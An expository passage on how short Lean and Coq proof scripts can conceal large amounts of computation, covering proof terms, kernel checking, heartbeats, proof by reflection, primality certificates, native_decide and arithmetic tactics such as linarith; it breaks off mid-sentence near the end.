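# How automation and computation hide the work behind short formal proofs

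## From proof script to checked proof: what can be counted

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language precise enough for a machine to check every step. Lean is one of the most widely used, and its users maintain a large shared library of formal mathematics called Mathlib. To prove something in Lean, a person (or, increasingly, a language model) writes a *proof script*, made up largely of commands called *tactics*. Each tactic runs a program that builds part of the proof. Some tactics make one small logical step, while others run a complete arithmetic solver or work through thousands of cases, but both kinds look alike in the script, where each takes up a word or two on a line. A script's length is therefore only a loose guide to how much work the machine does, and sometimes a shorter script takes more work to run.

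Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a language model to shorten Lean proofs, and they print several proofs before and after the treatment. One proves an answer from the 1984 AIME, an American school competition. In a sequence u each term is one more than the term before; the terms u₁ to u₉₈ add up to 137; the claim is that the even-numbered ones, u₂ + u₄ + … + u₉₈, add up to 93. The original proof, also by a language model, takes more than seventy lines and goes about it roughly as a student would. It shows that uₙ = u₀ + n, turns the given sum into 98u₀ + 4851 = 137 and the wanted sum into 49u₀ + 2450, and solves. Lean processes it in 0.91 seconds. The shortened proof is this:

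```
simp_all [Finset.sum_range_succ]
linarith
```

It takes 10.84 seconds, about twelve times as long. The lemma in brackets splits the last term off a sum. The simplifier `simp_all` applies it repeatedly until every sum is written out term by term, with 98 terms in the hypothesis and 49 in the goal. `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, then runs on the result.

Another of their pairs shows a worse slowdown, from 4.87 seconds for the longer proof to 74.63 for the shortened one. The theorem is that two positive whole numbers m and n with greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112 add up to at least 72. Both proofs start from the contrary assumption, derive that m and n are at most 71 and that their product is 896, and try cases. The longer proof fixes m and tries to rule that value out with `omega`, a quick arithmetic tactic, before going through values of n. This eliminates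 69 of the 71 values of m. The remaining two must be 28 and 32, which have the right product and a small enough sum, but a greatest common divisor of 4. The shortened proof drops the `omega` step and goes through every pair, about five thousand in all.

### What Lean does with a script

Shortening often speeds a proof up, and a case where it did makes a good specimen to follow through the machine. Gu and colleagues started from a tangle of intermediate claims that took 2.50 seconds, and their model replaced it with one word, which takes 0.50:

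```
theorem mathd_numbertheory_765 (x : ℤ) (h₀ : x < 0)
    (h₁ : (24 * x) % 1199 = 15) : x ≤ -449 := by
  omega
```

The statement is that if x is a negative integer and 24x leaves remainder 15 when divided by 1199, then x is at most −449.

Lean first parses the characters into a syntax tree. The next step is *elaboration*, which The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes as translating the user's notation into a much simpler core language. Lean runs tactics during this step. When the elaborator reaches `omega`, it starts a procedure for linear arithmetic over the integers, which assumes that x is greater than −449 and looks for a contradiction with the two hypotheses.

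When the procedure succeeds, it produces a *proof term*, which people rarely look at. In Lean's core language, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. The proof term is this expression with every lemma, every argument of each lemma, and the types of those arguments written out.

The proof term then goes to the *kernel*, a small trusted program that checks whether the term has the type it is supposed to have. The kernel receives no tactics, such as `omega`, and does no unification (working out the missing arguments of a lemma), which the elaborator must finish beforehand. If a bug in `omega` produced a bad term, the kernel would reject it, so users can trust the tactic without reading its code. Because proof terms are explicit, other people can write independent checkers, and there are kernels in Rust and in Lean itself as well as the official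 one in C++.

Lean goes through these stages one declaration at a time, then saves the results to a file. Another file that uses the theorem loads the saved version without running `omega` again.

In Lean's manual, "compilation" means turning Lean code into executable programs, a separate stage that doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. But people who time proofs use *compile time* to mean elaboration time plus kernel checking time, and the phrase has that meaning from here on.

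### Measuring the script, the term and the check

*Script length* is measured from the proof's text, before Lean runs anything. Gu and colleagues count tokens using a tokenizer written for Lean. Their count ignores comments and line breaks, and a long name counts no more than a short one. Counting characters or lines is also common. By any of these counts, the `omega` proof is about as short as a proof can be.

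*Term size* is the number of nodes in the proof term, so it only exists once elaboration has finished. It comes in two versions, and the difference between them can be enormous. Suppose p is a proof of some statement P. Pairing p with itself gives a proof of "P and P". Pairing that proof with itself gives a proof of "(P and P) and (P and P)", and so on. Count p as one node and each pairing as one node, and leave out the types that a real Lean term would also carry. Written out in full as a tree, the term after k rounds contains two copies of the term from the round before plus one new node:

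$$T(k) = 2\,T(k-1) + 1, \qquad T(0) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T(k) = 2^{k+1} - 1.$$

But because the two copies are identical, a program can store the earlier term once and have the new node point to it twice. Each round then adds one node, for a total of k + 1.

| Rounds of pairing | Nodes as a tree | Nodes with repeated parts stored once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 4 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 11 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 21 |
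| 30 | 2,147,483,647 | 31 |

A script for this needs about one line per round, so thirty lines could yield a term of 31 nodes if repeated parts are counted once, or two billion if every copy is counted. A program that prints the term in full, or traverses it without recording where it has been, has to process all two billion nodes, while a checker that records which parts it has already checked can work with the 31. Real proof terms repeat themselves less neatly, but they do repeat, if only because the same types appear in one lemma application after another. A figure for "term size" therefore means little unless its author states which count it is.

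*Kernel checking time* is the time the kernel takes to check the proof term, excluding the time spent running the script and its tactics. One can measure it by saving the terms and running a checker on them. Lean's benchmark page *Checker "official"* lists version 4.35.0 of the official kernel as checking all of Mathlib in 33.7 minutes, using 9.9 gigabytes of memory. The time depends on the checker as well as the terms. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presents a kernel written in Lean that can also verify all of Mathlib and runs between 20% and 50% slower than the official one.

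### Compile time and heartbeats

Most studies of Lean proofs report compile time, because it can be measured by simply timing Lean on a file. Gu and colleagues measured it by running Lean with its profiler on and subtracting the time spent loading the library, which is the same work for every proof but takes more or less time depending on what the machine already has in memory. The total includes both elaboration and kernel checking, so we can't tell from the 10.84 seconds for the AIME proof how much time Lean spent running `simp_all` and `linarith` and how much the kernel spent checking their output. Gu and colleagues attribute the slowness to large proof terms, which would slow both steps.

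The kernel's share of the time can be substantial. In *Is count_heartbeats broken*, a discussion that Kudryashov (2025) opened among Mathlib's contributors, Michael Stoll posted a short lemma from number theory with its profile. One tactic took 3.5 seconds and "type checking" took 4.3. The second figure is very likely the kernel's time, since the kernel does type checking and the profiler lists the tactic separately. If so, checking the finished proof took more than half of the time.

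The elapsed time for a file can be less than the sum of its elaboration and kernel checking times. Lean's *v4.17.0* release made it possible to run the two in parallel, so the kernel can check one theorem while the elaborator works on the next.

Seconds also depend on the computer, so Lean has another measure, the *heartbeat*. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Timing*, the heartbeat count is the number of "small" memory allocations that a thread performs (a thread is one of the strands of work a program can run in parallel), and it is meant to let Lean abandon a runaway proof at about the same point on any hardware. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's original author, explained in *Heartbeats*, a discussion started by Dorais (2021), that users see the count in thousands and that it restarts with each command. Mathlib's `#count_heartbeats` command prints the count, which is about 51 for a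 proof that 42 = 6 × 7. The usual limit for one declaration is 200,000.

Heartbeats are an approximate measure of time, and the count can vary slightly between runs. The documentation for Mathlib's heartbeat-counting command includes a trivial definition that takes 7 heartbeats on some runs and 8 on others. De Moura also pointed out that a program that allocates a few very large arrays can use a great deal of memory while adding few heartbeats.

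Heartbeats very probably include the kernel's work, counted on whatever thread the kernel is running. Lean's documentation does not settle this, because it defines heartbeats by allocations on the current thread and does not mention the kernel. However, Lean's code passes the heartbeat limit to the kernel along with each declaration, and the kernel can return a "deterministic timeout" error. It would be strange to give the kernel a limit if its allocations did not count.

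The heartbeat count can miss work done on other threads. In 2023, in a discussion that Kim Morrison opened as *let's not crank maxHeartbeats as low as possible*, Kyle Miller looked up how the counter works and warned that it might be unreliable in such cases. Lean has since moved much of its work onto other threads. Stoll's lemma took several seconds but registered only 336 heartbeats, hardly more than a line of arithmetic. With parallel elaboration switched off (`Elab.async false`), it registered 126,266. The missing heartbeats must belong to tactics, the kernel or both, and nobody in the discussion separated them. Morrison proposed a fix the same day, in September 2025, that makes the command switch off parallel elaboration automatically.

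The safest reading is that a heartbeat count taken with parallel elaboration off covers elaboration and most likely the kernel too, while a count taken with it on may miss nearly everything. Gu and colleagues took their counts with it off. It is worth checking which setting was used for older or less careful counts.

### The search that found the proof

All of these measures start from a finished script, so they leave out the work a person or program did to find it.

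Compile time does include some searching, which is easy to confuse with the searching it leaves out. `nlinarith`, a tactic for inequalities with products in them, takes a list of hints and searches for a combination that proves the goal. It repeats this search every time Lean elaborates the file. In one proof of an inequality from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the original script gave `nlinarith` eighteen hints and took 5.57 seconds; the version by Gu and colleagues' model gives it six and takes 1.20. In both cases, the kernel receives the combination that worked but not the ones that failed.

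Someone found which six hints to keep by trial and error, which happened once, before the script reached its final form. The amount of trial and error is unusually easy to work out for Gu and colleagues' procedure. For each proof, the model proposed 64 shorter versions, the program kept the shortest one that Lean accepted, and the model started again from there. The procedure ran six rounds this way, then two more with 1,024 proposals each. That makes 2,432 candidates per proof, of which at most eight were kept, one per round. Across 269 proofs, the total was more than 650,000 candidates. Many were not valid proofs. In a separate run with 64 attempts per proof, Lean accepted 63.2% of the candidates for problems from miniF2F, a set of formalized competition problems, and 26.8% for the harder problems from PutnamBench, which come from an undergraduate competition.

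None of this is recorded in the finished proof. The `omega` proof above is one word long and compiles in half a second, yet Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, the language model that wrote the longer original, did not find it in 64 attempts. A lucky guess and a month of computing can produce the same script, with the same length, term size, kernel checking time and compile time. To know how much work the search took, one needs a separate record from whoever ran it.

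Script length is one of many things that can be counted, and it is easy to measure. A few lines of code can count the tokens in any script without starting Lean, and the answer is the same on every machine. People also tend to take a short proof for a simple or elegant one. Gu and colleagues call length a "natural notion of simplicity", though their method would work with any measure that a program can compute. They had practical reasons as well. Seed-Prover, another language model that writes Lean proofs, solved the first problem of the 2025 IMO with 4,357 lines of Lean, sixteen times as many characters as the same proof in ordinary mathematical prose, and hardly anyone will want to read that. Because length is so easy to compute, it makes a convenient reward for getting a model to write more readable proofs.

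## Proof by reflection: letting the kernel compute

Even a small calculation can require a long formal proof. Grégoire, Théry and Werner illustrate this with 2 + 2 = 4 in *A computational approach to Pocklington certificates in type theory* (2006). If a proof may use only the facts that 0 + n = n and (n + 1) + m = 1 + (n + m), it starts at 4 = 4 and passes through 0 + 4 = 4 and 1 + 3 = 4 before it reaches 2 + 2 = 4. Each extra unit in the first number adds a line, so a proof that 1,000,000 + 1 = 1,000,001 would take about a million lines.

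Lean avoids this by letting the kernel calculate, and so does Coq, a French proof assistant (now renamed Rocq) that supplies most of the older examples below. In both systems the language of proof terms includes a programming language, and addition is one of the programs. If two expressions compute to the same value, the kernel treats them as equal. It does the same with whole statements, by what logicians call the *conversion rule*:

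$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash p : A \qquad A \text{ and } B \text{ compute to the same statement}}{\Gamma \vdash p : B}$$

Here Γ is the list of current assumptions, and p : A means that p is a proof of A. By this rule, any proof of A is also a proof of B, so a proof of 4 = 4 is also a proof of 2 + 2 = 4. The usual proof of 4 = 4 is a single word, `refl`, short for reflexivity, the fact that everything equals itself. When the kernel checks `refl` against 2 + 2 = 4, it runs the addition program, gets 4 on both sides and accepts. The additions take time, but the proof term does not record them.

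*Proof by reflection* puts this rule to work on harder statements. Someone writes a program that checks statements of a certain kind and proves, once, that its positive answers are always right. After that, each statement of the kind needs only a short proof that has the kernel run the program. Grégoire and colleagues' simplest example is a program `test` that tries to divide n by every number from 2 to n − 1 and returns `true` if none of them goes in. The theorem that makes it useful is a *soundness theorem*:

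$$\forall n,\ \ \mathrm{test}(n) = \mathrm{true} \ \rightarrow\ \mathrm{prime}(n).$$

To prove that 1789 is prime, one applies the theorem to 1789 and gives `refl` as the proof that test(1789) = true. The kernel carries out 1,787 divisions and accepts the proof. The proof for a forty-digit prime would differ only in the number, but no computer could finish checking it.

The logician Henk Barendregt gave the name *Poincaré principle* to the idea behind this, that calculations need no proof. In ordinary mathematics, an author states the result of a calculation and readers who doubt it can redo it. Under the principle, the kernel does this checking. The name honours Henri Poincaré, whose *La Science et l'Hypothèse* (1902) is cited in *Autarkic Computations in Formal Proofs* (Barendregt and Barendsen, 2002). In the abstract of an earlier talk, *Efficient computations in formal proofs*, Barendregt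 observed that proof assistants had made it fairly easy to formalize reasoning, but that using the result of a calculation in a formal proof (that some n is prime, say) still took special work.

### Two proofs that 256 is even

The amount a proof term shrinks is easiest to see when one can count every symbol. Chlipala's *Library Cpdt.Reflection*, a chapter of a Coq textbook, proves that 256 is even. Coq's basic natural numbers are unary: `O` is zero, `S` means "one more than", and 3 is `S (S (S O))`. Evenness has two rules: zero is even (`Even_O`), and n + 2 is even whenever n is (`Even_SS`). The script `repeat constructor` applies these rules until nothing is left to prove. The resulting proof term uses `Even_SS` 128 times and ends with `Even_O`.

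When Coq prints this term, it looks like a plain chain of 128 links, but the printout leaves something out. Every use of `Even_SS` also carries the number n it applies to, written in unary. The outermost one carries 254, the next 252, and so on down to 0, so the number of `S` symbols in these arguments is

$$254 + 252 + \dots + 2 + 0 = 127 \times 128 = 16{,}256.$$

The reflective proof uses a program `check_even`, which strips two `S` symbols at a time from a number until it reaches 0 or 1. Chlipala wrote it so that its positive answer comes with a proof of evenness attached, which makes a separate soundness theorem unnecessary. A small function, `partialOut`, then takes the proof out of the answer. The whole proof term is

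```
partialOut (check_even 256)
```

The proof contains the number 256 twice, once visibly and once in a hidden argument, so it consists of 512 `S` symbols plus a wrapper that is the same size for every number. For 255, `check_even` returns "no" and `partialOut` produces a proof of the trivial statement `True`, which Coq rejects as a proof that 255 is even.

For an even number n, the step-by-step term contains n(n − 2)/4 of these symbols and the reflective term 2n:

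| Number | `S` symbols, step by step | `S` symbols, by reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16,256 | 512 |
| 2,000 | 999,000 | 4,000 |
| 7,000 | 12,246,500 | 14,000 |

These figures count the term as a tree. Most of the tree is repetition, because the unary number 254 contains 252, which contains 250, and so on. A program that stores each repeated part once could keep the whole step-by-step proof in a few hundred nodes. In *Reification by Parametricity*, Gross, Erbsen and Chlipala make this point about the proof for 7000 but warn against relying on such sharing. The Coq version they used did not share repeated parts. Even in a system that did, every program that handled the term would have to preserve the sharing, and a single step that lost it would bring back the full size. Chlipala concludes that it is safer to keep the tree itself small.

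Reflection also takes less time. For the number 2000, Gross and colleagues measured 1.8 seconds when applying the rules one by one and 0.004 seconds for the reflective proof. In the step-by-step proof, the system must build and check nearly a million symbols to do what a simple program does in a thousand steps, so in this example reflection removes work as well as hiding it.

Coq can also confirm that the short and long proofs are equal. The soundness proof is a program that takes a number and evidence that the checker returned `true`, and computes a proof that the number is even. If the author has written it in a form that Coq can run, it produces the same chain of constructors as `repeat constructor`. The kernel treats expressions as equal if they compute to the same value, so `reflexivity` proves that the short proof equals the long one. The kernel can still accept the short proof without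 expanding it into the long one.

### Turning a statement into data

A number is already data that a program can examine. Most statements are not. Malecha and Bengtson, in *Extensible and Efficient Automation through Reflective Tactics*, use the equation

$$x \oplus 2 \oplus 3 \oplus 4 \;=\; 4 \oplus 3 \oplus 2 \oplus x,$$

where ⊕ is an operation for which neither order nor bracketing matters. A person sees at once that both sides contain the same four items. But a program inside the proof assistant's logic can't look at how an expression is written; it can only use the expression's value, and x has no known value. So the proof needs a preparatory step, *reification*, which translates the statement into data that describe its form. It then goes like this:

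1. A tactic reads the equation and writes each side as a piece of data. The left side becomes R 0 ⊕ N 2 ⊕ N 3 ⊕ N 4, in which N marks a known number and R 0 stands for "unknown number 0". A separate table notes that unknown number 0 is x.
2. A checking function, `Mcheck`, flattens both pieces of data into lists and compares the lists, ignoring order.
3. The soundness theorem states that if `Mcheck` returns `true` for two pieces of data, then the expressions they describe are equal, whatever the unknowns are.
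4. Reflexivity proves that `Mcheck` did return `true`, and this is the point where the kernel runs it.

The proof term contains only the theorem's name, the two pieces of data, a reflexivity proof and the table. Its size grows in proportion to the size of the equation. A proof that moves the items into place one swap at a time is often at least quadratic in size, according to Malecha and Bengtson, because each step restates the expression.

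Nobody has to trust the tactic that translates the equation into data. The kernel runs another function that turns the data back into an ordinary expression, then compares the result with the original equation. A faulty translation would produce a different equation, and the kernel would reject the proof.

Translating the statement into data takes time, and it happens during elaboration, before the kernel starts. Gross and colleagues report that with popular methods this step often takes most of the proof's total time, unless someone writes a special plugin for it. They tested their own method against 18 others. It was faster than 16 of them in every case and faster than another in some cases, and only a plugin was faster. For a large statement, the elaborator can therefore spend a long time on the translation even when the script is one word, the term is compact and the kernel checks it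 quickly.

The choice of data can matter even more than the speed of translation. The simple evenness checker takes just over three minutes to prove that 10 × 10 × … × 10, with nine tens, is even, because it works with a billion in unary. Gross and colleagues wrote another checker that reads the expression as written. It uses the rule that a product is even if either factor is, so it never multiplies anything out and finishes instantly. Both proofs are essentially a soundness theorem and a reflexivity step, and a reader would find very little in either to show which one takes three minutes.

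### Certificates for large primes

Trial division is too slow for large primes, and even a cleverer checking program is limited without outside help. A *certificate* can provide that help. It is data, found by a search, that lets a simpler program confirm the result without repeating the search. Barendregt called this the skeptical approach because the proof assistant accepts outside help but checks it. In the alternative autarkic approach, the proof assistant does all the computing itself.

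For primes, the certificate can come from a theorem that H. C. Pocklington published in 1914. Let F be a divisor of n − 1 that is larger than √n and whose prime factors p₁, …, pₖ are known. Then n is prime if there is a number a, the *witness*, such that

$$a^{\,n-1} \equiv 1 \pmod n \quad\text{and}\quad \gcd\!\left(a^{(n-1)/p_i} - 1,\; n\right) = 1 \ \text{ for each } i.$$

*PrimeCert*, a current Lean library for such proofs, includes an example small enough to check by hand. For n = 31, it gives the witness 3 and the factored part F = 2 × 3 = 6, which is just above √31 ≈ 5.57. The power 3³⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 31, as the theorem requires. The powers 3¹⁵ and 3¹⁰ leave remainders 30 and 25. Subtracting 1 from each gives 29 and 24, and neither shares a factor with 31.

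The theorem works because its conditions restrict the possible prime factors of n. If q is a prime factor of n, the smallest positive exponent k for which a^k leaves remainder 1 on division by q must be a multiple of F. Since k also divides q − 1, q is larger than F and hence larger than √n. But every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so n cannot be composite. In the example, a prime factor of 31 would have to be one more than a multiple of 6, so it would be at least 7, which is larger than √31.

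Checking the conditions takes some arithmetic with remainders, but finding F is far harder because it means factoring much of n − 1. Grégoire and colleagues left the factoring to a C program outside Coq, and used a refinement of the theorem by Brillhart, Lehmer and Selfridge that needs F to reach only about the cube root of n. The program also finds certificates for the prime factors of F, then for the primes in those certificates, and so on down to small primes. It then writes a Coq proof with two commands. The first applies the soundness theorem to the certificate, which contains the number n, the witness a, the partial factorization, a square root that one of the refined conditions needs, and the list of certificates for smaller primes. The second asserts by reflexivity that the checker returns `true`, and postpones the test until Coq's final check so that it runs only once. Both commands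 rely on a library of 6,653 lines of proof script, which Grégoire and colleagues had to write only once because it works for all primes.

Caprotti and Oostdijk had earlier used Pocklington certificates in Coq but built explicit deductions from them. Grégoire and colleagues compared the two methods on a 3.6 GHz Pentium 4:

| Prime | Size, deduction | Size, reflection | Time, deduction | Time, reflection | Time, reflection with virtual machine |
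|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1234567891 | 94K | 0.453K | 3.98 s | 1.50 s | 0.50 s |
| 1111111111111111111 | 223K | 0.664K | 17.41 s | 16.67 s | 0.66 s |
| (2¹⁴⁸ + 1)/17 | 1.2M | 0.798K | 350.63 s | 338.12 s | 2.77 s |

The last prime, with 44 digits, was the largest that anyone had proved prime by hand. Reflection made its proof about 1,500 times smaller but saved less than 4% of the checking time, because Coq still had to do nearly all the same arithmetic. Running the checker on a *virtual machine*, a faster way of executing programs, made the check about 120 times quicker. The script and the proof term stayed the same, so a reader cannot tell from them whether the check takes three seconds or nearly six minutes.

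The paper's results for Mersenne primes, which have the form 2ᵖ − 1, show an even wider gap between certificate size and checking time. The certificate for 2³¹ − 1 is 0.527K, and Coq checks it in 0.51 seconds. The certificate for 2³²¹⁷ − 1, which has 969 digits, is 7.766K, and Coq takes 94,344 seconds, or about 26 hours, to check it. The second certificate is about 15 times as large as the first but takes about 185,000 times as long to check.

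For these numbers, a program based on the Lucas test is better. The test starts with S₀ = 4 and computes each next term as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ² − 2. For p > 2, the number 2ᵖ − 1 is prime exactly when it divides Sₚ₋₂. The certificate contains only the number and its exponent, so no one has to factor anything. Coq took 14,680 seconds, a little over four hours, to check the same 969-digit prime this way. The Lucas certificate is both smaller and faster to check than the Pocklington certificate for that prime. Among the Pocklington certificates, the smaller ones were faster to check too, but because their primes were smaller.

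These times are out of date, because Grégoire and colleagues used a processor that is now old and Coq stored their numbers as lists of bits, which they named as the main remaining bottleneck. Lean's kernel handles large natural numbers with GMP, a fast arithmetic library written outside Lean. Bhavik Mehta, who maintains PrimeCert, pointed this out in *Primality proofs for primes related to EC crytography*, a discussion that Butterley (2025) opened to ask for a proof that 2²⁵⁵ − 19 is prime. Butterley needed the proof to verify some cryptographic code, and Kenny Lau, PrimeCert's other main contributor, posted a link to one within a few hours.

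PrimeCert offers both Pocklington's test and the cube-root refinement, and its proofs rely only on Lean's kernel. Its showpiece is a prime of 60 digits. The certificate starts from a few small primes and reaches the big one in four steps, each of which proves a number n prime from a factored part of n − 1:

| Number to prove prime | Factored part of the number minus 1 |
|---|---|
| 73471 | 2 × 31 |
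| 32560621 | 2² × 3 × 29 |
| 3586530508831189 | 2² × 73471 |
| 236684…333971 (60 digits) | 2 × 32560621 × 3586530508831189 |

Every factored part uses only primes that the certificate has already dealt with: 31 helps to certify 73471, which helps to certify 3586530508831189, which helps to certify the 60-digit number. The last factored part has 24 digits. Pocklington's original test would need about 30, the length of the big prime's square root, but this version needs only about 20, the length of its cube root. In exchange, as *PrimeCert.Pocklington3* explains, it must also search for small divisors and check that a certain number is not a square. The library includes a Python script that finds the factors, or the user can get them elsewhere. As in Coq, finding the factors does not affect the time Lean takes to check the result.

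Lean is difficult to compare directly with Coq's successor. In Butterley's discussion, Bas Spitters quoted a figure from the documentation of coqprime, the corresponding Coq library, of about nine hours to prove that a number of about 1,200 digits is prime. He added that the figure was old and asked how long Lean would take, but nobody gave a time.

### Reflection on demand: `decide`

Lean has a general-purpose tactic for proof by reflection, called `decide`. It works on any statement for which Lean can find a *decision procedure*, an algorithm that settles every statement of a given class. Lean puts these procedures together from the form of the statement. For `2 + 2 ≠ 5`, it combines a procedure for equality of numbers with one for negation, so the user doesn't have to write any translation into data. `decide` then runs the procedure and, if the answer is yes, produces a proof term. Kyle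 Miller described this term in *About native_decide*, a discussion started by Moreira-Rosa (2025). For a statement t it amounts to

```
of_decide_eq_true (Eq.refl true)
```

The first part of a proof by reflection is a soundness theorem, which states that if the procedure for t returns `true`, then t holds. The second part is a proof by reflexivity that the procedure does return `true`. The proof term looks much the same whether the procedure compares two small numbers or goes through a million cases.

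Plain `decide` runs the procedure twice. The elaborator runs it first to see whether the tactic succeeds, and the kernel runs it again when checking the term. `decide +kernel` skips the first run. Miller says it is nearly always faster when it succeeds, but plain `decide` can fail faster, which matters for other tactics that try it on many goals. Adding `+kernel` therefore makes the script slightly longer and usually shortens the compile time, but the kernel still does the same computation.

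According to the Lean Language Reference, both variants may get stuck on procedures whose recursion Lean justifies by a separate proof of termination, because running such a procedure means evaluating that proof too. Lean 4.29 added a tactic for these cases, `decide_cbv`. Różowski (2026), in *Experimental `cbv` and `cbv_decide` tactic in nightly*, uses the method behind it to prove that the 200th Fibonacci number is divisible by 3, from a definition on which `rfl`, Lean's reflexivity tactic, fails. The method requires no new axioms and no trust in the compiler. It is built on Lean's simplifier, so its proof terms probably record rewriting steps, which ordinary reflection avoids.

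### Computing outside the kernel: `native_decide`

Kernels run programs slowly compared with ordinary software because they are designed mainly to be trustworthy. `native_decide`, also written `decide +native`, uses Lean's compiler to turn the decision procedure into code that runs much faster. Lean then accepts the answer without reproducing it in the kernel.

Until early 2026, the kernel called the compiled code during its check. The proof term contained the computation and a general axiom allowing compiled code to settle it. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced a change that took effect with Lean 4.29. The tactic now runs the compiled code itself. If the result is `true`, it adds a new axiom asserting exactly that result, and the proof term refers to the axiom. The mid-2026 edition of The Lean Language Reference, written for version 4.32, describes the same behaviour and says that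 Lean's developers will eventually remove the old mechanism.

| Tactic | Where the procedure runs | Kernel's share of the computation | Trust needed beyond the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| `decide` | elaborator, then kernel | all of it, a second time | none |
| `decide +kernel` | kernel | all of it | none |
| `native_decide`, since Lean 4.29 | compiled code, during elaboration | none | the compiler and its substitutions |

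As a result, a proof by `native_decide` can have a one-word script, a tiny term and a kernel checking time close to zero, however long the computation took. The computation adds to its file's compile time, but anyone who loads the saved file or rechecks the saved terms gets the axiom without rerunning the computation. Compile time is also only a rough measure of the work, since compiled code can do far more in a second than the kernel can. Moreira-Rosa replaced `native_decide` with ordinary tactics in a project on physical units and found the new proof about ten times slower.

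This saving requires trusting more software. If a compiler bug makes a computation wrongly return `true`, Lean will add a false axiom, from which one can prove anything. Lean also lets library authors replace a function with a faster one when the program is compiled, and a proof by native evaluation depends on every such replacement giving the same results as the original. Before the change, Carneiro (2025) wrote in *ofReduceBool and all that* that users were trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler", which he thought made the old axiom pretty much useless except as a warning sign.

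How serious this is depends on who chooses the program. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes tactics that always run the same vetted code as generally trustworthy. Its example is `bv_decide`, which uses native code to check certificates from a SAT solver (a program that decides whether a formula of true/false variables can be made true). It advises more caution about `native_decide` in general use, because the author of a proof can then choose both the program and the replacements. Mathlib does not allow `native_decide`, and independent checkers can't confirm proofs that use it because they have no Lean compiler to repeat the computation.

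Readers can at least see when a proof depends on native evaluation. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms behind a theorem, and a normal proof uses at most three: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. A proof by native evaluation used to add `Lean.trustCompiler` to the list. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0-rc1 (2026-02-17)* (2026), it now adds a separate, automatically named axiom for each computation, such as `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5`. A script that searches only for `Lean.trustCompiler` will miss every native proof written with a recent version of Lean, so flagging any axiom outside the standard three is safer.

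The boundary between the kernel and the compiler also differs between systems. In Butterley's discussion, Henrik Böving pointed out that Rocq's kernel has two fast evaluators built in, which do roughly what `native_decide` does outside the kernel in Lean. One is the virtual machine that made the 44-digit prime so quick to check. The other goes back to *Full reduction at full throttle* (2011), in which Boespflug, Dénès and Grégoire translated Coq's programs into the programming language OCaml, compiled them with its standard compiler and typically got a fivefold speedup over Coq's existing methods. A proof checked by the kernel alone can therefore use compiled computation in Rocq but not in Lean, which makes kernel checking times hard to compare between the two systems.

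## Arithmetic, simplification and case-splitting tactics

Most Lean proofs rely less on `decide` than on a few common tactics for arithmetic, simplification and case analysis. These tactics run during elaboration, and the script doesn't show how much work they do or how much of it ends up in the proof term. A tactic for inequalities may try many combinations of assumptions and keep only the one that works, while a tactic that splits a problem into cases has to keep a proof for every case.

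### `linarith` and its multipliers

`linarith` proves linear inequalities, which can add unknowns together and multiply them by fixed numbers but not by each other. Here is a small example:

```
example (x y : ℚ) (h₁ : 2*x + y ≤ 4) (h₂ : x + 2*y ≤ 4) : x + y < 3 := by
  linarith
```

The tactic assumes the opposite of the goal, x + y ≥ 3, and looks for a contradiction. It moves every term to one side, so that each assumption compares an expression with zero:

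$$2x + y - 4 \le 0, \qquad x + 2y - 4 \le 0, \qquad 3 - x - y \le 0.$$

Then it searches for multipliers that make the unknowns cancel when it adds the assumptions up. Here 1, 1 and 3 work:

$$1\cdot(2x + y - 4) \;+\; 1\cdot(x + 2y - 4) \;+\; 3\cdot(3 - x - y) \;=\; 1.$$

Each expression in brackets is at most zero, so the sum should be too, but it equals 1. The multipliers are a certificate that can be checked with a line of algebra, regardless of how they were found.

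Mathlib's documentation gives the general rule. If the assumptions are tᵢ Rᵢ 0, where each Rᵢ is <, ≤ or =, the search has to find natural numbers kᵢ such that

$$\sum_i k_i t_i = 0, \qquad \text{with } k_i > 0 \text{ for at least one strict inequality.}$$

The sum is then both zero and less than zero. None of the assumptions in the example is strict, so `linarith` itself supplies the fact −1 < 0. Adding this fact with multiplier 1 changes the total from 1 to 0.

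Finding the multipliers is the hard part, and Mathlib has two methods for it. The older one, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, removes one unknown at a time. To remove y, it adds the negated goal to `h₁`, which gives x ≤ 1, and adds twice the negated goal to `h₂`, which gives x ≥ 2. Adding these results removes x and leaves 1 ≤ 0. The multipliers are therefore 1 for `h₁`, 1 for `h₂` and 3 for the negated goal. However, removing an unknown with p upper bounds and q lower bounds can produce pq new inequalities, and the next elimination has to start from all of them. Mathlib therefore uses the simplex algorithm, a standard method from linear programming, by default.

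The search leaves no trace in the proof. Mathlib's documentation calls the search program an "untrusted oracle" because Lean checks its answer separately. `linarith` calls another tactic, `ring`, to prove that the weighted sum is zero, and uses a few lemmas about inequalities to prove that it is negative. The documentation notes that this step does not use reflection, so the algebra appears in the proof term. The term therefore grows with the assumptions the certificate uses, while the search also has to handle the unused ones.

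`linarith` is a decision procedure for linear assumptions about rational and real numbers, so it always finds a contradiction if they have one. It can fail on whole numbers because it has only limited means of ruling out fractions.

### `nlinarith` and its products

`linarith` treats a product such as xy as another unknown, with no connection to x or y. `nlinarith` can prove more because it adds facts about products before starting the same search. It adds the fact that every square in the assumptions or the goal is nonnegative, and it multiplies the assumptions together in pairs.

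Suppose that x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 3, and the goal is xy ≥ 6. Neither x − 2 nor y − 3 is negative, so their product is not negative either, and `nlinarith` adds xy − 3x − 2y + 6 ≥ 0 to the list. The rest is a linear problem with xy as an unknown:

$$(xy - 3x - 2y + 6) + 3(x - 2) + 2(y - 3) = xy - 6.$$

Nothing on the left is negative, so xy − 6 isn't either.

A list of m comparisons contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of products grows roughly as m². Hints also count as comparisons, so adding one hint to a list of 25 adds at least 25 products, and Lean has to multiply out each of them before the search begins.

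This explains the speedup in the 1983 IMO problem (`imo_1983_p6`), where Gu and colleagues' model cut eighteen hints to six. The problem asks for a proof that

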